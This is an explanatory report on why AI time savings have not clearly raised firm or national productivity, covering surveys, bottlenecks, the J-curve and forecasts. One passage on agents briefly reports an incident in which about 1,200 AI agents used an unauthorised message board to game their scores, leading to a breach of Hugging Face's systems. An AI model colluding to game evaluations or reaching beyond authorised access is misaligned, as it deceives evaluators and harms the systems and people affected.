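American workers estimate that AI saves them 2.2% of all working hours, but company accounts do not yet show whether output has risen to match. A saved hour raises output only if the worker spends it on something useful, nobody has to spend it fixing what AI produced, the next person in the process can take on more work, and someone wants the result. Workers say they rarely spend the time resting, so much of the loss probably happens later, when people check the AI's output or work waits for the next person. But nobody has traced saved hours through to a firm's sales.

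### What workers do with the time

The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including accounting, software development and teaching. With Statistics Denmark, they matched each worker's answers to official records of monthly pay and hours.

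Users said they saved an average of 25 minutes on each day they used a chatbot. Most did not use one every day, so the average saving was 2.8% of their working hours. It ranged from 0.6% for teachers whose schools did not encourage chatbots to 6.8% for marketing professionals whose employers did.

In an updated version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), 85% of users said they had moved saved time to other tasks. About 30% said they spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. These shares overlap and count users, not saved hours, and people may be reluctant to admit to slack. In *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (2026), former Google executive Louisa Loran suggests that employees may keep quiet at work about the time they save because, where a firm gives AI as its reason for cutting jobs, showing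 those savings can feel like arguing for their own redundancy.

An American poll of 1,068 people, commissioned by the time-tracking software company Hubstaff, found much less extra work. Only 26% of AI users put saved time into additional tasks, although 46% said they were expected to handle more, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). The Danish and American answers may be compatible, because someone who starts the next item on an existing list has moved to another task without taking on extra work.

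"Other tasks" can also cover very different kinds of work. A lawyer who saves an hour on a contract might spend it on billable advice to another client or on unbillable work such as tidying up old templates, and would give the same answer to the Danish survey in either case.

Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Among Danish chatbot users, 8% of those whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% of those whose employers promoted them. Roughly 35% of the new tasks involved reviewing AI output or complying with rules, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Ten percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot also had new work because of AI, mostly dealing with their students' use of it. But most users reported no new tasks, so this work can't account for most of the saved time.

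Saved hours are also concentrated in a few people, which affects how a firm can use them. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 9% of American workers save eight or more hours a week and account for over half of the hours saved. Five such people in one team free up enough time for a 40-hour job, whereas the 40 users in the hundred-person firm save only two hours each. However, time savings rise steeply with seniority, and a firm can't easily combine a fifth of the finance director's week with a fifth of the head of sales'.

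### Pay, hours and jobs in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard used the Danish registers to check whether saved time changed anything that employers record. They compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupations, before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but that whole gap existed before ChatGPT.

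The first version of the study followed workers until June 2024 and the update until December 2024. Neither found an effect on earnings or hours, and the update rules out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported saving more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also saw no change in staff numbers relative to workplaces that didn't encourage it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary from RFBerlin, which published the update, 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

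Output can rise while pay stays flat. The first version of the study estimated that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. If users became 2.8% more productive, their pay would rise by at most 0.2%, or about $160 on a salary of $80,000. The study could not detect a rise that small, and the employer could have kept nearly all of the gain.

Workers' hours did not fall, and neither did employment at their workplaces. The saved time must therefore have gone into more or better output, or been used at work without improving output. Humlum and Vestergaard can't tell which, because their data on firms' revenue end in 2022.

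AI's effects on firms may also have changed since 2024. Using other Danish data, Bonin and colleagues found that small firms that adopted AI in 2023 had fallen well behind in employment by late 2025.

### Checking and repairing AI output

EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) describes a European Central Bank survey from June 2026 in which 56% of workplace AI users said they completed more work. Those who saw no increase most often blamed the extra time they spent on review.

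Workday estimates that reworking AI output uses up 37–40% of the time AI saves, based on a survey of 3,200 leaders and employees at companies with at least $100 million in revenue, described in *Companies Are Leaving AI Gains on the Table* (2026). HR Dive reports that highly engaged employees lost 1.5 weeks a year to fixing AI output. If the 37% applies to these employees too, they saved about four weeks before rework and 2.5 weeks after it. Workday sells software for managing staff, so it has a commercial interest in its advice that companies invest more in people.

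Sometimes one worker saves time with AI but leaves a colleague to fix the output. Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" for AI output that looks finished but does little to advance the task. In their survey of 1,150 American desk workers, described in BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp estimates that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees $9 million a year.

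Most of that cost would exist without AI. A BetterUp scientist quoted in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* says the two hours are only about 20 minutes longer than they would have been if the sender had not used AI. By that estimate, AI is responsible for about a sixth of the $9 million, or $150 per employee per year. At $40 an hour, that is less than four hours of work a year, while the St. Louis Fed estimates that AI saves the average American worker about 44. But the 20 minutes may understate the problem, because AI also makes it easy to send long memos that nobody would otherwise have written.

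Passing work on to colleagues also distorts surveys of time saved. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. One complained that colleagues who sent AI-generated documents with a request to verify them were "subcontracting the work to ME". The sender of such a document can truthfully report that AI saved an hour, but that answer leaves out the hour the recipient lost.

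### When another stage sets the pace

Suppose drafting takes up 30% of the working time on a sales proposal. If AI halves the drafting time, the whole proposal takes 15% less working time (0.30 × 0.5). Someone who does every stage alone can finish about 18% more proposals in the same hours (1 ÷ 0.85). But if different people handle each stage, the slowest stage determines how many proposals the office can send.

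In a hypothetical office, a drafter, an expert reviewer and a manager each work 40 hours a week. Each proposal takes three hours to draft, five to review and two for the manager to approve. The drafter could write 13 proposals a week, but the reviewer can review only eight.

| What changes | Proposals sent per week |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| AI halves drafting time | 8 |
| AI halves drafting time, but each draft takes an extra hour to review | 6.7 |
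| AI halves reviewing time instead | 13.3 |
| No AI, but all three people share all the work | 12 |
| All three share the work, and AI halves drafting time | 14.1 |

If AI halves drafting time in an office where review limits output, the drafter saves 12 hours a week, a tenth of the office's total, but the office sends no more proposals than before. If the drafter uses that time to write more, unreviewed drafts pile up. If AI drafts also take longer to check, the office sends fewer proposals than it did without AI. Halving review time instead would raise output by two-thirds, at which point drafting would become the limit.

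The bottom two rows show how success stories about AI and redesigned work can overstate AI's effect. Sharing the work raises output by half without any AI, and AI then raises that higher output by about 18%. A firm that made both changes together would send 76% more proposals and might credit AI with the whole increase.

Real offices show signs of the same problem. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, changes per reviewer doubled as developers used AI to write more. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, quotes the workplace consultant Brian Elliott, who says AI has sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it. In an experiment cited in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, workers mainly used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for tasks that needed no coordination with others. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that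 frequent AI users surveyed by Gallup said they now spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in collaboration. If handovers and approvals limit how quickly work is finished, faster writing will do little to raise the firm's output.

### Fixed demand and AI fees

Firms need only a limited amount of some kinds of work. A firm with 100 employees needs 100 payslips a month, however quickly the payroll clerk can prepare them. A teacher who plans lessons faster still has the same class, though the lessons may improve. In such cases, the firm gains from the time saved only if it cuts hours or gives the worker something else useful to do.

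AI fees lower a firm's profit but not its output per hour. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that one in five respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of operating costs. The share was 25% in technology and 12% in consumer goods and retail. AI companies often charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Prices per token have fallen, but use has grown faster, particularly for complex reasoning and software agents. If the price halves while use triples, the bill rises by 50%.

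AI may save firms more than it costs even when they report cost limits. McKinsey's high performers reported limits on coding agents about three times as often as other respondents, which suggests that the limits partly reflect heavy use. Some AI spending also replaces spending on software, since 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build its own with coding agents. 60% expected to invest more in AI over the next year. But many firms may not know whether their spending pays off. At a dinner for human resources executives that Peck attended, one executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought.

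### Does reorganising the work help?

If the losses come from how a firm arranges its work, rearranging the work should recover some of them. The firms McKinsey calls high performers redesign workflows more often than other firms, but this is a correlation, and redesign may not have caused their profits. The best evidence so far comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), which reports a randomised experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups.

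*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes an experiment with start-ups in a ten-week programme. All of them received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A random group also studied cases of firms that had reorganised their production, teams and business models around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Since both groups had the same tools, the experiment tested the value of knowing where to use AI.

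Start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy, and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for labour did not change, and their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower. One company that repairs or installs things at customers' premises rebuilt its dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection as a chain of AI modules.

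Those are very large effects for a few case studies, but a handful of firms may have produced much of the rise in revenue. Kim, Kim and Koning found the largest gains at the 90th percentile and above. Suppose each group has 100 firms, and 90 of them earn $1,000 each. The other ten earn $20,000 each in one group and $46,000 each in the other. Average revenue would be $2,900 in the first group and $5,500 in the second, or 1.9 times as much, even though a typical firm earned the same in both.

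Doubling revenue is also much easier for a firm that has hardly any. One start-up in the programme went from no revenue to $40,000 with four customers. A founder can change how the whole company works in a week, whereas a bank has to work around existing customers, old computer systems and managers who each control part of the process. Large firms could still gain more in total because they have more inefficient processes to fix, but this experiment can't show whether they would. A company with hundreds of branches could run a closer test by giving every branch the same AI tools and reorganising a random half.

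The case studies may also have worked by making founders more ambitious. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of reorganisation, because the researchers assigned the lessons and left each firm to decide what to change.

In another randomised experiment, however, access to AI advice alone had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* tested a business assistant based on GPT-4 with entrepreneurs in Kenya. The result fits the idea that firms need to know where AI is useful, but small Kenyan businesses and high-growth start-ups differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

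Marginal Revolution's *AI-Native Firms* (2026) reports that start-ups built around AI from the beginning are 25% smaller than others of the same industry and age, with fewer managers and entry-level workers, but that investors value them about equally. This implies more value per employee, although valuations depend on expected future profits and investors may be too optimistic about AI. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, also found that these start-ups stay small largely by building AI into the product they sell, not just by adding tools to existing workflows. An established manufacturer can't do the same by redesigning its approval process.

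### Could better agents make reorganisation unnecessary?

Some of these obstacles may last only as long as AI can do just part of a job. An AI agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking, and one that can draft, review and send a proposal leaves fewer people waiting for each other. If AI halved the time each of the three stages takes in the invented office, output would double to 16 proposals a week without anyone changing roles.

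GitHub data analysed by Demirer and colleagues provide some support for this view. Coding agents were associated with a larger rise in software releases than autocomplete was, although the amount of code grew far faster than the number of releases.

The need for human approval can limit how much AI raises output. Even if AI drafted and reviewed proposals instantly, a manager who spends two hours approving each one could approve only 20 in a 40-hour week. The firm could let an AI agent approve them instead, but that would mean reorganising who has authority. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost*, argue that hierarchy and incentives can cancel AI's benefits however good the technology becomes. Their model scores a firm from 0 to 1 on each factor and multiplies the potential gain by both scores, so a firm that scores 0.7 on both gets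 about half of that gain. They do not measure either score in real firms.

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) separates the technical difficulty of a task from its organisational difficulty. After a merger, for example, a human resources employee may need to work out when each person's service officially began. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, some of whom disagree or hold confidential information. Of 522 prominent AI benchmarks, only 23% are described as testing any such organisational condition, and almost none test working with colleagues. High scores on the other benchmarks are therefore little evidence of whether agents can do such work. Two of the researchers work at Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks, so they have an interest in demand for new ones.

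Agents can coordinate with each other, as the optimistic view requires. Barres and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which around 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to try to game their scores, which led to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows that agents can coordinate, but it also gives firms a reason to keep people in charge of approvals.

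Companies may hesitate to rely on a system even when it works. Loran describes an airline that built software to plan crews and aircraft together. The software had proved its value, but controllers took 18 months to go from accepting half of its recommendations to nearly all, because they were responsible for passengers' safety. Rob Hornby of the consultancy AlixPartners told Peck that companies which fear liability for an agent's mistakes are stopping the activity. Better agents should make fewer such mistakes, but the firm still has to decide who is responsible for the rest.

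## Could the productivity gains be delayed?

Weak results today could be the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which firms look less productive while they reorganise and see gains later. Factory electricity and the computer are the best-known precedents. This explanation is plausible for firms that are rebuilding their work around AI, but most firms that use AI don't seem to have started doing that.

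### How the J-curve works

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) starts with general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which many industries can use and keep improving over time. To benefit from one, a firm has to make complementary investments, such as training staff, writing software and changing who does what. These create intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form. When a firm pays its own staff to redesign a process, its accounts usually show only their wages, rather than an asset as they would if it bought a machine.

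Suppose 100 workers each make one unit a year. The firm has five of them spend a year redesigning the process while the other 95 carry on as before. The next year, all 100 work in production and make 108 units.

| | Units made | Value of the redesign work | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| During the redesign | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
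| Afterwards | 108 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% and then rises by 13.7% (108 ÷ 95), although the true improvement is 8%. In the middle row, the redesign is valued at its cost of five units. An executive surveyed in the year of the fall might say AI had done harm, and one who compared the last two years would give it too much credit.

This firm recovers its five lost units in under eight months. If the redesign had taken four years, it would have lost 20 units and needed another two and a half years to make them up. A study of many such firms could also find very little gain, because the firms start at different times. If half are in the middle row and half in the last, average output is 101.5 units, a gain of 1.5%.

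For growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the correction for one type of investment is

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (i − k)

Here s is the investment's share of output, i is the investment's growth rate, and k is the growth rate of the capital stock it has built up. The multiplier m is the value of everything the firm builds for each dollar of investment that accountants record. If every $1 of software comes with $4 of unrecorded training and redesign, m is 5.

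Suppose software investment is 2% of output and grows by 15% a year, while the stock of software grows by 10%. Measured productivity growth is then too low by 4 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.4 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock is still growing by 10%, measured growth is too high by the same amount. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms are still investing heavily.

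Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the multiplier m by comparing companies' market value with their recorded assets. Each dollar of research and development capital was associated with roughly two to three dollars of market value. Correcting for this hardly changed estimated productivity growth, because research spending had risen steadily for decades. Software spending had grown much faster, but they had no equivalent company data for it, so they assumed an m of about 10, guided by an earlier study of computer capital.

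After correcting for hidden investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. They judged that AI accounted for a small but growing part of this gap. Their method assumes that investors value companies correctly, so if investors are too optimistic about AI, it will overstate the amount of hidden capital.

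Even large hidden investment may not explain a period of weak productivity growth. In the 2018 version of the paper, correcting for hidden investment raised growth more in the boom of 1995–2004 than in the years that followed, which made the later slowdown look worse.

### Electric motors and computers

In steam-powered factories, a single engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, which drove the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machinery to about 1883. Manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

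The large gains came decades later, when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one section without stopping the whole plant. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 (about 2% in total) and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929 (about 68% in total). Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

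This delay arose mainly because factory owners put off rebuilding while their old plants still worked, and because electricity from power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Bad measurement was not the main reason. A firm that buys chatbots but keeps every handover and approval is in a similar position to the mill with one large motor.

Personal computers spread through offices from the late 1970s, but American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth* shows that output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by 1.2% to 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995. Growth rose to 2.5% a year in the late 1990s and 3.0% in the first half of the 2000s, then fell to 1.7% in the three years to 2008.

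By 2005 output per hour was about 13% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 1.5% after 1995.

David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and a new labour market together. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages in the 1920s were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David also stresses that the path from one technology to the next depends on circumstances and earlier choices. The precedents show that a long delay can end in a large gain, but they don't show how long AI's delay will last or whether it will end the same way.

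### AI in American factories

The most direct test of the J-curve for AI is a study of manufacturing, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It uses a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021 and data on about 55,000 firms from 2012 onwards. The AI included camera systems that inspect products and software that forecasts sales or helps maintain equipment. All of it predates ChatGPT and the generative systems that firms use now. About 23% of plants used some AI in 2021.

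McElheran and colleagues scored AI use on a scale. Among plants with similar equipment, staff and management, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity (TFP). When they compared firms with their own past between 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2%.

Another method estimated a 44% productivity loss, but only for the roughly 3% of plants in the sample whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise. It compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with similar plants whose managers didn't. The plants that didn't name it used slightly more AI (0.08 standard deviations) and had about 6% lower output per worker. To estimate the effect of a full standard deviation, the method multiplies this productivity gap by about 12, which also multiplies any part of the gap that is unrelated to AI.

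For example, managers of well-run plants may be more likely to notice that they lack expertise. McElheran and colleagues found no clear productivity gap in groups of plants where the answer didn't predict AI use, which supports their method. Even so, the losses of 1–2% are a better guide to a typical plant.

The losses probably reflected real disruption, not just an accounting problem. Estimates from the same method show signs of that disruption, as AI led plants to hold more unfinished goods, use more robots and employ fewer people. The firm in the example of 100 workers, by contrast, lost nothing in the middle year, because it was building something worth as much as the missing output.

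Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 grew faster than others. Over those four years, one standard deviation more AI use went with 0.8% more growth in employment and 0.3% more in revenue per worker. The second figure is small compared with an earlier loss of 2%. The average also hides large differences by age, which can be worked out from the study's estimates:

| Age of firm | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in revenue per worker, 2017–2021 |
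|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3% | +1.1% |
| 25 years | −2% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4% | 0 |

These figures are approximate because they assume the effect changes smoothly with age, and because the two columns measure productivity differently. But they suggest that young firms gained without an initial loss, while old firms lost productivity and had not recovered it by 2021. The J-curve in the averages may therefore come partly from combining the two groups, and few firms may have followed the whole curve. McElheran and colleagues warn that the later gains could also be overstated, partly because the estimates leave out firms that closed.

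Older plants seem to have lost more because they gave up practices that had worked well, such as telling all employees the production targets and having them review performance figures. McElheran and colleagues estimate that giving up these practices accounts for about half of the TFP loss at plants more than 25 years old. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets or launching new products lost less, but competing on low costs didn't help.

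A chatbot changes a factory floor much less than a camera system does, so the early productivity loss from generative AI could be smaller. An agent that takes over ordering or scheduling might disrupt work as much as the older systems did.

### What should be visible by now?

The belief that the gains are delayed should weaken with each year they fail to appear, even though anyone who holds it can answer each disappointing result by asking for more time. Suppose an investor sees a 50% chance that AI will pay off within ten years, with each year equally likely, and a 50% chance that it never will. After five years without a payoff, the chance that AI will ever pay off has fallen to one in three, and after eight years to one in six.

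One prediction of the J-curve that researchers can already check is that firms should be investing heavily in intangible capital. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found in *AI, productivity, and work* that subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at smaller American firms and 54% at large ones. Training builds intangible capital, but a firm keeps nothing from a subscription once it stops paying.

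The larger cost may be staff time, which AI budgets leave out. In the hundred-person firm from earlier, five people working on redesign would cost $400,000 a year in pay, about 11 times what the firm would spend on AI at the median rate. Surveys rarely cover this time. The closest evidence is that about 28% of the AI users in McKinsey's survey said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows. A firm that has only bought subscriptions hasn't made the investment that would produce the later rise in a J-curve, so it is not at the bottom of one.

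If many firms were making that investment, more of them should report a fall in productivity. Most executives report no change, and only 1% of British adopters in the 2025 government survey said productivity had fallen. Some firms may not have noticed a loss, since a 1% drop in productivity is as easy to miss as a 1% gain. But flat results look more like the early years of electrification, when factory owners were putting off redesigning their factories.

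If the gains are delayed, early adopters should also be the first to see them, but the evidence is mixed. Among American small businesses that paid for AI regularly, younger firms had higher revenue within 18 months but firms aged eight years or more did not, which resembles the age pattern in manufacturing. The S&P 500 companies with the deepest AI use, however, had no clear advantage in revenue per employee. Executives' forecasts of larger gains don't help settle the matter, because people who wrongly believed in a delay would make the same forecasts.

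The best-supported prediction is that productivity gains follow reorganisation. In the start-up experiment, firms that studied how others had reorganised around AI were, within months, earning 1.9 times as much revenue as firms that had the same tools but didn't study those examples. A long delay therefore isn't inevitable for a firm with few old routines to undo. Nobody has run a similar experiment on large, established firms, where the J-curve matters most. If researchers recorded which large firms had reorganised this year and found no difference in output per worker between them and the others five years later, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

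Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest testing whether investment in AI brings substantial intangible investment with it. If it does not, AI does not yet qualify as a general-purpose technology in their sense, and there is no reason to expect a J-curve.

### Will AI take as long as electricity?

AI has spread much faster than electric motors did. Motors took nearly four decades, until about 1920, to overtake steam as the main source of power in American factories. Hazan reports that the share of European firms using AI rose from 8.7% to 20% in two years. A firm can subscribe to AI without putting up a new building, and AI can also write some of the software needed to connect it to older systems.

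Firms that start late can learn from those that went first. Japan borrowed its electrical technology from abroad, and by 1930 its factories had moved further towards electric power than American ones. Some small Japanese weaving mills went straight from hand looms to electric ones. If AI spreads in the same way, late adopters could catch up quickly, and an early adopter's lead might be too brief to show up in yearly accounts.

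On the other hand, AI tools change every few months, unlike electric motors. A company that redesigned its customer service around the chatbots of 2024 may have to redesign it again for agents. If the firm of 100 workers moved five people to a second redesign, its output for that year would drop from 108 units to 102.6, wiping out about two-thirds of its gain. Banks and insurers also have old computer systems that still work, so they have the same reason to wait that factory owners once had.

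### When the gain never comes

A redesign that fails looks like a successful one at the start. If the five workers spend a year on a process that doesn't work, output goes from 100 to 95 and back to 100. Measured productivity rises by 5.3% in the last year, though the firm is no more productive than before the redesign and has lost five units of output. A recovery is therefore evidence of a gain only if productivity ends up higher than before the fall.

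A country can also adopt the same technology as another and gain much less from it. British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s, but TFP in British manufacturing grew only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that American firms gained more because they had more experience adapting to high wages and because American schools had produced workers who could easily learn new routines.

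Even large gains can fade. American business output per hour grew 3.22% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.33% a year from 2004 to 2015, according to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017). According to Hazan, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey objects that the computer boom lasted barely a decade and was largely confined to the United States. Frey blames institutions, including regulation that slows innovation, and a decline in business dynamism.

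If young firms gain from AI sooner, they may also take customers from older competitors that are still reorganising. The economy's productivity could then rise even if many of the firms that adopted AI never become more productive.

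## Can national productivity statistics detect AI's effect?

American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that the Bureau raised this to 2.4% in December. Both figures are well above the average of 1.5% a year over the business cycle before the pandemic (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

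AI may explain part of the improvement. But its effect so far is probably no more than a few tenths of a percentage point a year, and the December revision alone was 0.3 points.

### What the data centre boom adds to GDP

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.4% (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Brown attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment, which was lifted by the AI build-out and software spending (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, compared with 12.7% for business investment as a whole (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

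GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Spending on building and equipping a data centre counts as investment. Suppose a cloud company builds one, spending $6 billion on imported chips and $4 billion on American builders and equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion, whether or not the company ever uses the data centre.

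Imports can therefore cancel much of the boom's effect on GDP. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that a surge in imported AI goods held back growth in the third quarter. Hazan reports that Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs' chief economist, said AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025.

The data centre boom can also raise output per hour before anyone uses the new centres. Rainey notes that data centres squeezed out home building. Suppose 1% of the country's working hours move from building homes, at $60 of output an hour, to making data centre equipment, at $120. If the national average was $80 an hour, it would rise by 0.75%, although nobody has become better at their job.

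Once a data centre opens, it raises labour productivity by increasing capital per worker. To show that firms using AI have become more productive, economists would have to find faster productivity growth in the industries that use it, after subtracting the growth that comes from extra capital.

### Share of tasks times saving per task

Economists often predict AI's effect on the whole economy by adding up savings on tasks. Suppose everything an economy produces in a year costs $100, and task i accounts for a share sᵢ of that cost. If AI makes the task cheaper by a fraction cᵢ, it lowers the total cost by the fraction sᵢ × cᵢ. Producing the same goods with fewer inputs raises TFP. For small changes,

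TFP gain ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … = S × C

where S is the share of all tasks that AI affects and C is the average cost saving on those tasks.

Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the economy's tasks, and assumed that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks. This gives S = 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6%.

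For the saving, he averaged a 40% cut in time from the ChatGPT writing experiment and a 14% gain from the study of customer service agents, which gives 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the saving in total cost is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%. The result is

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, less than 0.07 percentage points a year. In the $100 economy, AI would save 66 cents. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, the figure Hazan quotes, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and to check, and AI will probably save less on harder ones.

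His inputs are now old. The 20% comes from a 2023 assessment of language models, the 23% from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT.

American workers' own estimates for mid-2026 provide newer inputs. By these estimates, 100 hours of work would have taken 102.2 hours without AI, and the part that AI helped with would have taken 8.5 of those hours. AI therefore affected about 8.3% of their work and cut the time for that part by 26%. The saving per task is almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate, but AI already affects nearly twice the share of work that he expected after ten years.

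| Assumptions | Share of tasks (S) | Cost saving (C) | Total TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's, for ten years | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| American workers' reports, mid-2026 | 8.3% | 13.9% | 1.2% |
| Firms use AI for all of Acemoglu's 20% | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI agents also halve the labour in those tasks | 20% | 26.8% | 5.4% |

The 1.2% is too high if workers overestimate their savings or if some of the saved time never becomes output, which seems likely. It could also be too low, because it excludes non-generative AI and AI that runs without a person. The last two rows are hypothetical. Spread over ten years, even the 5.4% adds only about half a percentage point a year.

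The formula also treats AI as a way to make today's goods more cheaply. It leaves out new products and faster research, so it doesn't set an upper limit on what AI could add.

### Why other forecasts are higher

Some economists base their forecasts on past technologies instead of on tasks. According to Hazan, Philippe Aghion and his co-authors expect AI to raise productivity growth about as much as computers or electricity did in their time. This approach assumes that AI is comparable to those technologies, which is part of what the forecast is meant to establish.

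Other researchers count both the capital that firms build up and the gain in total factor productivity (TFP). Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio do this for software and AI. They expect a much larger effect in the United States than in Europe, which has a smaller technology sector and invests less per worker.

Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would raise productivity by about 15% over a decade. Even if extra capital supplied its usual 30% of that gain, AI would have to affect nearly three-quarters of all tasks to produce the rest at Acemoglu's rate of saving per task. The forecast can therefore be right only if AI saves much more per task or produces gains that his formula leaves out.

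The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts that accompany the British government's budget. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts that trend productivity growth will reach 1.1% in 2031, with AI contributing nearly a fifth of that. It calls the scale and timing of this small boost "highly uncertain".

The OBR expects AI to have a larger effect later. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) describes an earlier OBR analysis in which AI could add as much as 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade.

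The consultancy BCG bases its British estimate on what AI can do now, and says the OECD gets higher figures because it assumes better AI. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* gives an estimate that depends on British firms closing the gap between what AI could do for them and what it delivers. The technology company Bytes commissioned that research.

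| Estimate | Country | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | Less than 0.07 |
| OBR, by the medium term | UK | 0.2 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Europe | About 0.3 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | US | Up to 1 |
| BCG | UK | 0.3–0.8 |
| Growth in workers' reported time savings | US | About 0.5 |
| The Productivity Institute | UK | 0.5–0.7 |
| Aghion and co-authors | Not specific to one country | 0.8–1.3 |
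| Goldman Sachs | Not specific to one country | 1.5 |

Some of the spread comes from what the forecasters measure. Acemoglu's figure is for TFP, while most of the others are for labour productivity, which also rises when firms add capital. If only half of the additional hours workers save became output, the estimate based on those hours would fall to about a quarter of a point, close to the OBR's figure.

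### What the official figures miss

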